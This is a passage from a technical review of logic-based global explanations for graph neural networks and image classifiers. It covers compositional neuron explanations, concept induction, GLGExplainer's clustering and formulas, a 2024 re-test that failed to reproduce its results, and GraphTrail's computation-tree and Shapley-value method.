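La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, found a clearer case of this in image networks. To describe a neuron's weak activations as well as its strongest ones, they divided the activations into five ranges with k-means and searched for a separate formula for each. The average IoU was 0.27 in the lowest range and 0.09 in the highest. But the formulas for the lowest range were mostly lists of colours and very common things, such as Black OR Blue OR Grey. They got the same kind of formula everywhere when they ran the method on untrained networks, so the best-scoring formulas described nothing that the network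 had learned.

The higher ranges were more informative. One neuron responded to streets in increasingly specific contexts as its activation rose, and another responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. By La Rosa and colleagues' rough count, only about 15% of neurons responded to related things in every range. A formula that accurately describes a neuron's strongest activations can therefore leave out most of what the neuron does.

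### What the vocabulary leaves out

A search over a fixed vocabulary cannot find a concept outside that vocabulary. Mu and Andreas found a neuron with the formula cradle OR autobus OR fire escape. When they looked at the images, they saw that it detected vertical rails, for which their data had no label. The formula was the closest approximation in the available words, and nobody could have guessed the real concept from a score. They warn that a network may have learned a concept even when the search finds no explanation for it.

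The same problem can hide the correct rule for a GNN. Lu and colleagues applied GCNeuron to BAMultiShapes with a vocabulary based on numbers of neighbours. No concept in that vocabulary represents a house, a wheel or a grid, so the explanation could not state the dataset's "exactly two of the three shapes" rule even if the GNN had learned it perfectly. Someone could add "is part of a house" to the vocabulary, but only after suspecting that houses matter. Azzolin and colleagues therefore present their own formulas as having the advantage of requiring no prior knowledge.

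One response is to use a much larger vocabulary. *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023) uses a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia. Concept induction is a form of logical reasoning that looks for a description true of every positive example and no negative one. For each neuron, the positive examples are images that activate it to at least 80% of its maximum, and the negative examples are those that activate it to at most 20%.

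Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, tested the resulting labels on new images. They searched Google Images for each label, ran the images through the network, and accepted the label if at least 80% of them activated the neuron. They accepted "crosswalk" for one neuron, which was active on 165 of 186 images found with that label and on 29% of the images for other labels. They accepted a label for 20 of the layer's 64 neurons.

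Many of the rejected labels had fitted the original images almost perfectly. The label "paper towels and jar" correctly separated 99.9% of one neuron's positive and negative examples, but none of the new images for that label activated the neuron. With so many possible descriptions, some will fit a limited set of examples by chance, so testing on new data matters more as the vocabulary grows. The test Dalal and colleagues used was also lenient because it ignored how often a neuron was active on other images. They accepted "central reservation" for a neuron that was active on 96% of the images for that label and on 85% of all the others.

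Even with a hierarchy of two million classes, a description could not include an unlabelled object, because Dalal and colleagues connected their images to the hierarchy only through objects that people had already labelled. In a user study that Dalal, Rayan and colleagues report in *Towards a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, people also found concepts from concept induction harder to understand than those suggested by the language model GPT-4, and explanations written by humans were better than either. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026) adds that labels from concept induction name the objects a neuron responds to but not the visual properties that cause the response.

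Another response is to let users add words as they go. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, replaced human labels with a model that can mark any named object in an image. For one neuron, the original vocabulary had produced only terms for brand names. After looking at the images, they added "shop" and "window shop", and the new formula fitted better. The search ignores suggested words that do not fit the neuron, so users can guess freely, though they still have to think of the right word.

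The same work shows that a vocabulary borrowed from another task can produce irrelevant explanations. La Rosa and Gilpin probed a bird classifier with labelled images of ordinary scenes. One of the best matches was "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328, far above the average for strong activations, although classifying birds does not require recognising pool tables. In a study with 100 participants, explanations from the scene vocabulary scored 1.51 out of 5 for relevance to the bird task, compared with 4.30 for explanations from a vocabulary suited to birds.

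### From descriptions of neurons to a rule for a class

Xuanyuan and colleagues argue that even an imperfect formula requires less guesswork than a generated graph. A formula has one meaning, and the reader can tell from its score if it fits badly. The explanation also has a separate part for each neuron, while a graph generated by XGNN doesn't show where one reason ends and another begins. They also object that XGNN explains one black box with another, because it trains a second neural network for every explanation. They compared explanations side by side but did not ask users to interpret them.

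Even perfect descriptions of all the neurons do not give the reader a rule for the class. In the IMDB-BINARY example, the action neuron activates on actors with at most seven neighbours and the romance neuron on actors with at most five, so an actor with four neighbours counts towards both classes. Suppose each neuron has an activation of 1 on every actor who meets its condition, and a graph has twelve actors with at most five neighbours and six with six or seven. If the action neuron has a weight of 1, it contributes 18 to action. If the romance neuron has a weight of $w$, it contributes $12w$ to romance. With no other neurons involved, the graph is classified as action if $w$ is below 1.5 and as romance if it is above.

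The outcome depends on a comparison of weighted sums, which the two descriptions do not contain. The real model has 64 neurons whose activations vary from node to node, so a reader with the list of formulas and weights still could not work out the class of a new graph. Lu and colleagues make the same objection, describing GCNeuron's output as a summary of concepts, each scored for its association with a class, rather than a rule that someone could run. The output also has no fidelity score in the usual sense, because it does not include a predicted class to compare with the GNN's.

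A vocabulary written by people can avoid this gap. Köhler and Heindorf (2024), in *Utilizing Description Logics for Global Explanations of Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks*, search for a formula that describes the class itself rather than individual neurons. Their concepts are the node types already in the data, such as "business account" or "personal account", and the formula states how nodes of these types connect. They start with random formulas, extend them step by step, and keep the best. To score a formula, they either measure its fidelity directly or generate graphs that satisfy it and average the GNN's output for the class over those graphs.

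In their example, an account is fraudulent if it sends money to at least two business or personal accounts that each send money to a criminal. Anyone can check a new account against such a rule. But the version that Köhler and Heindorf implemented has only AND and "is connected to", with no OR, NOT or counting. The closest rule it can express is "sends money to a business account and to a personal account, each of which sends money to a criminal", which misses a fraudulent account that sends money only to business accounts.

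## Boolean formulas over learned clusters, 2022 to 2023

Köhler and Heindorf could write a rule for a class because the nodes in their data already had names, such as "business account". In most graphs, the parts that matter have no names, so GLGExplainer (Global Logic-based GNN Explainer) learns both the concepts and the formula that joins them. Azzolin and colleagues posted it in October 2022 and presented it in 2023 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. It was the first method to explain a trained GNN with Boolean formulas over learned clusters.

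The method uses a local explainer to pick out the pieces of each input graph that matter to the GNN's prediction. A second GNN sorts these pieces into clusters. The formula comes from a small logic network that learns which combinations of clusters go with which class.

### Cutting out the pieces

The pieces come from PGExplainer, which Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*. It gives every edge a score for how much the GNN's prediction depends on it. For the edge between nodes $i$ and $j$, the score is

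$$\omega_{ij} = \text{MLP}([z_i; z_j])$$

where $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the two nodes' embeddings in the GNN and MLP is a small neural network. The score determines the probability of keeping the edge, so a score of 2 means 88% and a score of −2 means 12%.

To train the small network, PGExplainer draws a random subgraph with these probabilities, runs the GNN on it, and compares the result with the prediction for the whole graph. It adjusts the scores until the sampled subgraphs reproduce the original predictions, with a penalty on size so that it does not keep every edge. A graph with 30 edges has more than a billion possible subgraphs, so Luo and colleagues make the search manageable by assuming that each edge is kept or dropped independently of the others. The same network scores the edges of every graph, so it can score a new graph without retraining, while GNNExplainer needs retraining for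 every explanation.

Someone still has to choose how high an edge must score to be kept. Luo and colleagues kept a fixed number of top-ranked edges and looked only at graphs that contained a known motif. For BAMultiShapes, Azzolin and colleagues sorted each graph's scores and cut at the first drop of at least 40%. In the series 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.40, that drop comes between the third and fourth edges. For Mutagenicity, Azzolin and colleagues chose the threshold at which PGExplainer best recovered the motif chemists already knew. They present their method as needing no prior knowledge, but this choice uses some in the first step and makes the method more likely to find a cluster of nitro groups later.

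The remaining edges form one or more connected pieces, and each piece counts as a separate local explanation. A molecule with a nitro group at each end can yield two explanations.

### Sorting the pieces into clusters

The second GNN turns each piece into an embedding of ten numbers. In the same space lie $m$ prototypes, which start at random positions and move during training. For a piece with embedding $e$, the method takes the squared distance to each prototype, $r_i = \|e-p_i\|^2$, and computes how strongly the piece belongs to prototype $p_i$:

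$$s_i = \log\frac{r_i+1}{r_i+\epsilon}, \qquad d(p_i, e) = \frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_{k=1}^{m}\exp(s_k)}$$

Azzolin and colleagues call $d$ a distance function, although it is highest for the nearest prototype. The logarithm comes from Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), who used it in *This Looks Like That* to compare parts of bird photographs with learned examples. The logarithm falls as the distance grows, and the small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero when a piece lies exactly on a prototype.

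The second formula, known as softmax, turns the $m$ scores into shares that add up to 1. It exponentiates the scores, which cancels the logarithm, so each share is one fraction divided by the sum of all the fractions. Suppose two prototypes are at squared distances of 0.1 and 1 from a piece. Ignoring $\epsilon$, the fractions are 1.1/0.1 = 11 and 2/1 = 2, and the shares are 11/13 = 0.85 and 2/13 = 0.15.

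Training adjusts the second GNN, the prototypes and the logic network together to minimise a loss with three parts:

$$L = L_{\text{surr}} + \lambda_1 \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\min_{g \in D}\|p_j - h(g)\|^2 + \lambda_2 \cdot \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{g \in D}\min_{j}\|p_j - h(g)\|^2$$

Here $D$ is the set of all pieces and $h(g)$ is the embedding of piece $g$. The first part penalises the logic network for disagreeing with the GNN:

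$$L_{\text{surr}} = -y(1-p)^{2}\log p - (1-y)\,p^{2}\log(1-p)$$

where $y$ is the class that the GNN predicts (0 or 1) and $p$ is the logic network's probability for class 1. The squared factors concentrate training on difficult graphs. If the GNN's answer is class 1, a graph with $p$ = 0.5 counts about 160 times as much as one with $p$ = 0.9. Without these factors it would count about seven times as much. In Azzolin and colleagues' tests, they made training faster but did not change the final results.

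The other two parts come from *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017), which introduced them for an image classifier. One pulls every prototype towards at least one real piece, so that no prototype ends up in an empty region where it would represent nothing. The other pulls every piece towards some prototype, which makes the pieces cluster.

No part of the loss rewards the second GNN for grouping pieces of the same shape. The third part tightens the clusters regardless of what they contain, and its weight, 0.00099, is about one-ninetieth of the second part's weight. The clusters form mainly because they help the logic network match the GNN.

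### From clusters to a formula

Before passing a piece to the logic network, the method discretises its shares by replacing the largest with 1 and the rest with 0, so (0.85, 0.15) becomes (1, 0). Rounding has no useful gradient, so training would stall at this step. To avoid this, the method uses a common technique of computing the output from the rounded values and the adjustments from the original shares.

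It then pools the pieces of each graph by taking the maximum in every position. A graph with pieces (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) becomes (1, 0, 1), which means it has pieces in the first and third clusters. The pooled vector does not record how many pieces are in each cluster, so no formula from this method can distinguish one nitro group from two.

The pooled vectors go into a logic explained network, a type of classifier that Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues (2021) presented in *Logic Explained Networks*. It takes concepts as inputs and outputs a formula along with its predictions. It can classify data itself or imitate another model, and here it imitates the GNN.

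GLGExplainer uses the variant from *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks*, by Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2021), in which concepts compete for influence. The first layer adds up the absolute weights attached to concept $j$, calls the total $\gamma_j$, and computes

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{\gamma_j/\tau}}{\sum_l e^{\gamma_l/\tau}}$$

where the user sets the temperature $\tau$. It divides every $\alpha_j$ by the largest one and leaves out of the formula any concept that falls below 0.5. With totals of 3, 1 and 1 and a temperature of 1, the results are 1, 0.14 and 0.14, so only the first concept remains. During training, a penalty on the entropy $-\sum_j \alpha_j \log \alpha_j$ favours networks that rely on few concepts. Azzolin and colleagues switched this penalty off because their discretisation already ties each piece to a single concept. What they kept was the procedure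 for extracting a formula.

That procedure builds a truth table in which each graph contributes a row with its pooled vector and the network's answer. The rows with the answer "yes" give a formula in disjunctive normal form, with one clause per row. Barbiero and colleagues call the table empirical because rows can repeat and a combination that never occurs in the data has no row. The formula gives no answer for such a combination.

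The discretisation matters because the formulas use only the binary entries in the table. Without discretisation, two graphs could enter the network as (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) and receive different answers, although both appear in the table as (1, 0), so no formula over the table could reproduce the network. When Azzolin and colleagues removed the step, the network still imitated the GNN well, but the extracted formulas scored less than half as high. They suspect that the network was using the exact positions of the pieces between prototypes, which a Boolean formula cannot express.

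### Three formulas

On Mutagenicity the method used two prototypes, and the result is small enough to follow completely. The table has three kinds of row:

| Piece in P0 | Piece in P1 | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | not mutagenic |
| no | yes | mutagenic |
| yes | yes | mutagenic |

The two mutagenic rows give (¬P0 ∧ P1) ∨ (P0 ∧ P1). Azzolin and colleagues omit ¬P0 and print P1 ∨ (P0 ∧ P1). Both formulas are equivalent to P1 alone, so the value of P0 makes no difference. P1 is the cluster of nitro groups, and P0 is a cluster of everything else, which they named "Others".

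The printed formula for the non-mutagenic class is P0, which stands for P0 ∧ ¬P1. The missing negation matters here because a molecule with a nitro group and some other highlighted piece satisfies P0, so a reader who took the printed formulas literally would put it in both classes.

The explanation therefore amounts to "mutagenic if PGExplainer highlights a nitro group". A nitro group that PGExplainer leaves out does not count, so the rule cannot be applied from the molecule alone.

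For BAMultiShapes, where class 1 should contain the graphs with exactly two of the three shapes, the method used six prototypes and produced these formulas, shown with their clauses rearranged by number:

- Class 0: P0 ∨ P1 ∨ P3 ∨ P4 ∨ P5
- Class 1: P2 ∨ (P1 ∧ P2) ∨ (P2 ∧ P3) ∨ (P2 ∧ P4) ∨ (P1 ∧ P3) ∨ (P1 ∧ P4) ∨ (P1 ∧ P5) ∨ (P3 ∧ P4) ∨ (P4 ∧ P5)

Every clause again omits its negations, so P0 in the first formula stands for P0 ∧ ¬P1 ∧ ¬P2 ∧ ¬P3 ∧ ¬P4 ∧ ¬P5. The class 1 formula has a total of 33 operators and concept mentions as printed, and 144 when written in full.

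Even without names for the clusters, the formula's pairs suggest what some of them represent. Leaving P2 aside, the formula includes every pairing of P1, P3, P4 and P5 except P3 with P5. This would fit if P1 and P4 were two of the shapes and P3 and P5 were both versions of the third. P0 never appears in a pair, which would fit if it represented pieces of the plain random graph. This is a guess from the pattern, and it can be confirmed only by examining the pieces themselves.

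Azzolin and colleagues made the third, new dataset from sensor records of face-to-face contacts over four days in a geriatric ward in Lyon. They cut the record into 1,760 small networks, each centred on a doctor or a nurse. The GNN's task was to classify the central person as a doctor or a nurse from the people around them. With four prototypes, the formulas were P0 ∨ P1 ∨ P3 for one class and P2 for the other. According to Azzolin and colleagues, these formulas match the common belief that nurses mostly deal with nurses and patients, and doctors more often with other doctors.

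The hospital formulas could not contain an AND, because Azzolin and colleagues kept only pieces that included the central person, and only one connected piece of a network can include them. Each network therefore belongs to exactly one cluster, and the formula lists which clusters go with which class. The Mutagenicity formula also reduces to a single concept. Of the three datasets, only the synthetic one shows the method combining concepts.

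### Putting names to the clusters

Ciravegna and colleagues require the inputs of a logic explained network to be concepts that people already understand. Their example is a classifier whose rule for "wolf" is snow AND tree, which immediately shows that the training photographs were biased. GLGExplainer's inputs do not meet this requirement, because a reader cannot interpret "P3 AND P1" until someone has looked at the clusters and named them.

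For each cluster, Azzolin and colleagues show five random members and one representative, the piece with the largest share for that prototype. A person looks at these and replaces P1 with "NO2" throughout the formula. The representative is only a close neighbour of the prototype, because GLGExplainer leaves each prototype wherever training puts it. In Chen and colleagues' bird classifier, training moves each prototype onto the nearest real image part, so the picture shows the prototype itself.

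One picture is enough to represent a cluster if all its members look alike. All five random members of the nitro cluster contained a nitrogen atom and two oxygen atoms. The five from "Others" were various arrangements of carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and sulphur, so none could represent the rest. The name "Others" is accurate, but a chemist learns from it only that the piece is not a nitro group.

P2 in the BAMultiShapes formula was harder to name because it contained pieces in which two or more shapes were joined, in any combination. Azzolin and colleagues labelled it "Mix". They explain that joined shapes occurred only in class 1, so the logic network needed just one cluster for all of them. A picture of one member could not show that the cluster included other combinations. For the readable formula they published, they rewrote P2 by hand as an AND of the shapes in it, which is not a step in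 the method itself.

This work must be redone for every run, because the cluster numbers are arbitrary. In an extended abstract from December 2022, the mixed cluster was P3, and the class 1 formula had four clauses instead of nine.

### A mistake that the formula exposed

The GNN trained on BAMultiShapes classified 94% of its training graphs correctly and 99% of its test graphs. Azzolin and colleagues broke down its accuracy on the training graphs by the shapes they contained:

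| Shapes in the graph | Correct class | GNN accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 100% |
| house | 0 | 100% |
| grid | 0 | 85% |
| wheel | 0 | 100% |
| house and grid | 1 | 100% |
| house and wheel | 1 | 98% |
| grid and wheel | 1 | 100% |
| all three | 0 | 0% |

The GNN put every graph with all three shapes in class 1. It had apparently learned the rule "at least two shapes" instead of "exactly two", which the labels follow. Graphs with all three shapes are rare and none were in the test set, so the test accuracy did not reveal the problem. The readable formula also puts these graphs in class 1, so it correctly describes the GNN's behavior. Azzolin and colleagues take this as a sign that the method could serve as a diagnostic tool.

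This is the best evidence in their work that a global formula can reveal something useful, though it depends on the hand-written step. None of the nine clauses joins three clusters, so graphs with all three shapes can satisfy the formula only through P2. A reader who had not examined that cluster would have missed those graphs. If PGExplainer cut out the three shapes as separate pieces, the graph would satisfy no clause in either formula.

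The extended abstract made a weaker version of the same argument. Its class 0 formula omitted the case of all three shapes, and Azzolin and colleagues presented this as evidence that they were explaining the GNN and not just the data. But they had discarded every graph that the GNN misclassified, including all the training graphs with three shapes, so the formula could not have included that case. The conference version explains every graph, so its result is much more convincing.

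### What the scores compare

Azzolin and colleagues report fidelity, accuracy and purity. The first four columns below give their test-set figures, and the last is calculated from the two accuracies.

| Dataset | Fidelity | Formula accuracy | GNN accuracy | Purity (1 is best) | Possible agreement of formula and GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.95 to 0.97 |
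| Mutagenicity | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.65 to 0.93 |
| Hospital | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.71 to 0.99 |

The papers' fidelity score compares the logic network with the GNN, and their accuracy score compares the formula with the true labels. Neither compares the formula with the GNN, which a reader would want to know. The main text of the conference version describes fidelity as a property of the formulas, but its appendix computes it from the logic network. The scores printed beside the raw formulas (0.98, 0.83 and 0.84) are labelled "fidelity" in the conference version and "accuracy" in a workshop version.

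The two accuracies limit how often the formula and the GNN can agree. On Mutagenicity, the formula is wrong on 21% of the molecules and the GNN on 14%. They disagree on 35% of the molecules if they never err on the same one, and on 7% if their errors overlap as much as possible. The true figure could be anywhere in that range, and only for BAMultiShapes is the range narrow enough to be informative.

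The discretisation should keep the formula close to the logic network. The network receives the same input for any two graphs with the same clusters, so the formula should return the network's output for any combination in the table. The fidelity of 0.81 on Mutagenicity is therefore probably about right for the raw formula too, but it does not cover the version with names, which nobody scored. The logic network was itself only trained to imitate the GNN's outputs. Ragno, Plantevit and Robardet (2025) later built a logic layer that models the GNN's decision function directly from its node embeddings.

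Azzolin and colleagues found that fidelity was higher than accuracy on all three training sets (0.96 against 0.92 on BAMultiShapes, for example), and conclude that the formulas follow the GNN more than the labels. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because fidelity was measured on the logic network and accuracy on the formulas. An input that fits the formulas for neither class or both automatically counts as an error for the formulas, but not for the network.

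The perfect purity on Mutagenicity also deserves caution, because the only labels were "NO2" and "Others", and the varied contents of P0 all counted as "Others". The BAMultiShapes figure averages six clusters whose purity varied widely (standard deviation 0.24), and Azzolin and colleagues attribute this variation to the mixed cluster. Purity also comes from the best of five runs, whereas fidelity and accuracy are averages over all five. Armgaan, Dalmia and colleagues re-tested the method in 2024 but failed to replicate these results and found impure clusters.

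### Choosing the number of clusters

The user has to set the number of prototypes. Azzolin and colleagues tried four values and measured fidelity and purity on validation data:

| Prototypes | BAMultiShapes: fidelity / purity | Mutagenicity: fidelity / purity | Hospital: fidelity / purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.93 / 0.42 | 0.83 / 0.97 | 0.88 / 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.93 / 0.73 | 0.83 / 0.99 | 0.89 / 0.80 |
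| 6 | 0.95 / 0.84 | 0.84 / 0.96 | 0.89 / 0.77 |
| 8 | 0.95 / 0.91 | 0.79 / 0.99 | 0.88 / 0.70 |

On BAMultiShapes, purity more than doubled between two prototypes and eight, while fidelity rose by only two points. Two clusters had to cover houses, grids, wheels, plain pieces and mixtures, so they could not each have had one meaning, yet the logic network agreed with the GNN on 93% of the graphs. The second GNN can achieve this by grouping pieces by the class they indicate. In the extreme case, one cluster would hold everything typical of class 1, and the formula would be a single symbol with excellent fidelity but no content. High fidelity is therefore very weak evidence that the clusters mean anything to a person.

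Extra prototypes brought almost no gain on Mutagenicity, although chemists know of many mutagenic groups besides nitro, possibly because the threshold for PGExplainer removed the other groups before the clustering began. Azzolin and colleagues acknowledge that poor local explanations lower the fidelity, and suggest using fidelity to judge a local explainer. However, a low score could equally come from the clustering or the logic network.

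They settled on six, two and four prototypes, the smallest numbers that gave satisfactory fidelity and purity. They wanted few prototypes because, they say, people prefer simple explanations, and they cite the psychologist George Miller's 1956 paper on the limits of short-term memory. Each added prototype also doubles the number of possible clauses, from 4 with two prototypes to 64 with six and 256 with eight.

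An experiment with eight prototypes shows how quickly the formulas grow. For the extended abstract, Azzolin and colleagues added a third class to BAMultiShapes for graphs with both a house and a ring of six nodes. Fidelity was 0.97, but the formula for class 1 had 13 clauses. Some did not fit the true rule, for instance because one cluster contained a few stray houses among mostly plain pieces.

Another clause was P1, a cluster of about 20 pieces, each the outer border of a grid. Each piece came from a graph with two shapes, but PGExplainer had highlighted only the border. Azzolin and colleagues went back to the original graphs and found that the clause reflects a bias in PGExplainer, although it reads as if the border of a grid were enough for the GNN to predict class 1. Barbiero and colleagues' procedure can rank clauses by the number of examples they cover and drop the rare ones, which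 might have removed this clause, but Azzolin and colleagues left that filter off to keep the experiment comparable with their others.

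## The 2024 re-test and formulas over computation trees

GLGExplainer's formulas depend on what its local explainer highlights, and other researchers had trouble reproducing those highlights. In a NeurIPS 2024 paper, Armgaan, Dalmia and colleagues re-ran the method and scored its formulas directly against the GNN. They also proposed GraphTrail, which uses no local explainer and builds its formulas from computation trees, the units a GNN works with.

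### Scoring the formula against the model

Armgaan, Dalmia and colleagues applied each GLGExplainer formula to a new graph by running PGExplainer on the graph, embedding the highlighted pieces, and assigning each piece to its nearest cluster. Nobody could do this by hand, so they also scored a version meant for readers. In that version, the subgraph closest to each prototype replaces the cluster, and a concept is true of any graph that contains this subgraph.

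| Dataset | Fidelity of the formula over clusters | Fidelity with one subgraph per cluster |
|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| MUTAG | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| NCI1 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

A score of 0.48 on a two-class task is about what guessing would achieve. A score of 0.00 is harder to explain, because always predicting the same class should get some graphs right. Presumably every test graph satisfied the rules for both classes or for neither, and both outcomes were counted as errors.

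The original fidelity of 0.96 on BAMultiShapes was measured for the logic network, not the formula. This difference cannot explain the drop in fidelity, because the original formula and the GNN must have agreed on at least 95% of the test graphs.

The choice of GNN also explains little of the difference. For BAMultiShapes, Armgaan, Dalmia and colleagues mainly used a graph isomorphism network (GIN), which sums the neighbours' vectors, while the original work used a graph convolutional network (GCN), which takes a kind of average. When they switched to a GCN, GLGExplainer scored 0.49 on BAMultiShapes and 0.63 on Mutagenicity. But their GCN was much less accurate than the original on BAMultiShapes (0.83 against 0.99), so the two groups were not explaining the same model.

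### Why the results differed

The appendix to the re-test shows randomly chosen members of GLGExplainer's clusters for all four datasets. Many clusters were mixed. In one run on MUTAG, the five subgraphs shown for one class were of four different types, and in another run, three similar subgraphs appeared under both classes. On BAMultiShapes, two of the clusters were empty and the rest looked nothing like houses, wheels or grids. This explains why the scores fell further when one subgraph had to represent a whole cluster. The evidence is only visual, though, because Armgaan, Dalmia and colleagues did not calculate purity scores to compare with the original 0.87 and 1.00.

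Their most serious objection concerns Mutagenicity. PGExplainer's public code for this dataset trains only on molecules that contain a nitro group (NO2) or an amine group (NH2), the two patterns researchers expected it to find, and Azzolin and colleagues had copied this setup. When Armgaan, Dalmia and colleagues included all the training molecules, the local explanations became more varied and GLGExplainer's performance fell.

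They call this "test data leakage", but the filter leaked the expected answer rather than test data. Like the threshold chosen to recover the known motif, the filter makes a cluster of nitro groups likely from the start, so finding one is weak evidence that the method can discover patterns that weren't supplied in advance. The objection does not apply to BAMultiShapes, which had the largest drop, because Azzolin and colleagues trained PGExplainer on the whole training set there.

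For the other datasets, Armgaan, Dalmia and colleagues say they could not reproduce the local explanations despite extensive tuning, and that the original paper did not disclose its PGExplainer settings. The second complaint is not quite fair, because the original appendix lists settings for BAMultiShapes, including five training epochs and a learning rate of 0.007. But Geng and colleagues, who re-ran GLGExplainer independently, found that the public code contains only the finished local explanations, not the program that generated them.

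Armgaan, Dalmia and colleagues emailed Azzolin and colleagues about the inconsistencies and got no response. Geng and colleagues report that Azzolin's group did reply to them, confirmed that it had also struggled to reproduce its results consistently, and blamed "high stochasticity" in training. The group's published figures had varied by only 0.03 on BAMultiShapes and 0.01 on Mutagenicity over five runs. If all five runs started from the same stored local explanations, this spread would not include the variation that PGExplainer introduces.

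The independent re-run by Geng and colleagues does not settle the dispute. They describe their fidelity scores for GLGExplainer as close to both the original results and the 2024 ones, but those two sets of results differ by a factor of two on BAMultiShapes. The original formula may well have described the original GNN correctly, but the re-test casts doubt on whether someone starting from scratch with a different GNN would get a formula worth reading.

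### What a GNN can see

GraphTrail starts from the fact that a GNN processes only the messages that reach each node, not whole subgraphs. A node's computation tree has the node at the root, its neighbours on the next level, and their neighbours on the level after that, with one level below the root for each layer of the GNN. A message can travel back along the edge it came from, so the same node can appear several times. The root, for example, appears again among its neighbours' neighbours.

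Two different subgraphs can have the same tree. Take a ring of three carbon atoms and a ring of six, with the atoms numbered in order, and a GNN with two layers:

| Level of the tree | Ring of three | Ring of six |
|---|---|---|
| Root | 1 | 1 |
| Neighbours of the root | 2 and 3 | 2 and 6 |
| Neighbours of atom 2 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 3 |
| Neighbours of the root's other neighbour | 1 and 2 | 1 and 5 |

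The numbers are only labels for the reader. The GNN receives the atoms' features, and every atom here is carbon. In both cases, the tree is a carbon with two carbon branches, each with two carbon branches of its own. Adding layers does not help, because every atom in either ring has exactly two carbon neighbours.

If every atom starts with the value 1 and each layer adds the neighbours' values to an atom's own, all the atoms in both rings hold 3 after one layer and 9 after two. More generally, nodes with the same computation tree get the same embedding in any message-passing GNN. The graph's embedding is the sum or mean of its node embeddings, so the GNN's classification depends only on which computation trees the graph contains and how many times each one occurs.

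This greatly shrinks the search for concepts. A graph with $n$ nodes can have up to $2^n$ subgraphs, but it has only $n$ computation trees, one for each node. The average molecule in Mutagenicity has 30 atoms, so it has 30 trees, compared with up to about a billion subgraphs. The whole dataset has about 131,500 trees, including many duplicates, which are easy to find. Armgaan, Dalmia and colleagues sort the branches of every tree into a fixed order and write the tree as a string, so two trees are the same if their strings match. By contrast, the time needed to compare arbitrary graphs can grow exponentially with their size.

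However, computation trees can be too specific as concepts, because a tree contains everything within reach of its root. With three layers, as in the GraphTrail experiments, the nitrogen atom in nitrobenzene has a different tree from the one in 2-nitrotoluene, where an extra carbon is three steps away. GraphTrail therefore treats them as two concepts, although a chemist would recognize the same nitro group in both molecules.

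The problem is worse for nodes with many features. Armgaan, Jain and colleagues later pointed out that large real-world graphs rarely contain the same subgraph twice with identical features, so they looked for groups of nearby embeddings instead. Lu and colleagues also return to clusters in TreeX. They accept the argument for using trees rather than subgraphs, but they let each node's embedding represent its tree and group similar embeddings with k-means, so two slightly different trees can count as one concept.

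Identical trees always have identical embeddings, but a particular GNN may also give different trees the same embedding. GraphTrail's candidates are therefore the distinctions that a GNN of this depth could make, and the trained GNN may make fewer.

### Choosing trees with Shapley values

GraphTrail ranks the trees by their Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. A player's Shapley value is the average amount by which the team's result improves when that player joins, taken over every possible order of joining. For tree $i$ out of $m$ trees, it is

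$$\psi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\big(V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)\big)$$

where $S$ runs over all sets of trees that do not include $i$. $V(S)$ measures how well the GNN classifies when it can use only the trees in $S$. To calculate it, Armgaan, Dalmia and colleagues leave all other trees out of the graph's embedding, take the logarithm of the probability that the GNN gives to the correct class, and add up these logarithms over all the graphs.

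Suppose there are only two trees, A and B. $V$ is −0.7 with neither, −0.3 with A alone, −0.5 with B alone, and −0.2 with both. A adds 0.4 if it joins first and 0.3 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.35. B adds 0.2 or 0.1, so its value is 0.15. The two values add up to 0.5, the total improvement from −0.7 to −0.2.

With $m$ trees there are $2^m$ sets to try, so GraphTrail samples some of them and estimates the values with a weighted linear model. It also calculates each tree's embedding only once. It then gets a graph's embedding for any set of trees by multiplying each stored embedding by how often its tree occurs and adding the results, without another round of message passing. The method is still slow, taking about five and a half hours on Mutagenicity in tests by Geng and colleagues, compared with 12 minutes for GLGExplainer. A faster version that ranks the trees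 on a sample of the training graphs lost four points of fidelity on MUTAG and at most one point on the other datasets.

The selection matters, since fidelity dropped by between 14 and 32 points when Armgaan, Dalmia and colleagues chose trees at random instead. But their value function scores trees by how much they help the GNN predict the true label, which is odd for a method that explains a model. A tree that regularly leads the GNN to the wrong answer lowers $V$, so it gets a negative value and is unlikely to be selected, even though someone checking the model for faults would want to see it in the formula. Using the GNN's own predictions in place of the true labels would avoid this.

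### Searching for a short formula

GraphTrail keeps the $k$ trees with the highest values and looks for a formula that joins them, using symbolic regression. This technique searches for an equation that fits a set of data without fixing its form in advance. Scientists usually allow it arithmetic operations, but adding or multiplying trees would make no sense to a reader, so GraphTrail allows only AND, OR, NOT and XOR. XOR (⊕) is true when exactly one of its two parts is true. For each class $c$, the search looks for the formula $f_c$ that minimises

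$$L(f_c) = \text{disagreements with the GNN} + \alpha \cdot \text{length}$$

where length is the number of operators and concept mentions. With α = 1, adding three symbols is worthwhile only if the longer formula agrees with the GNN on at least four more graphs.

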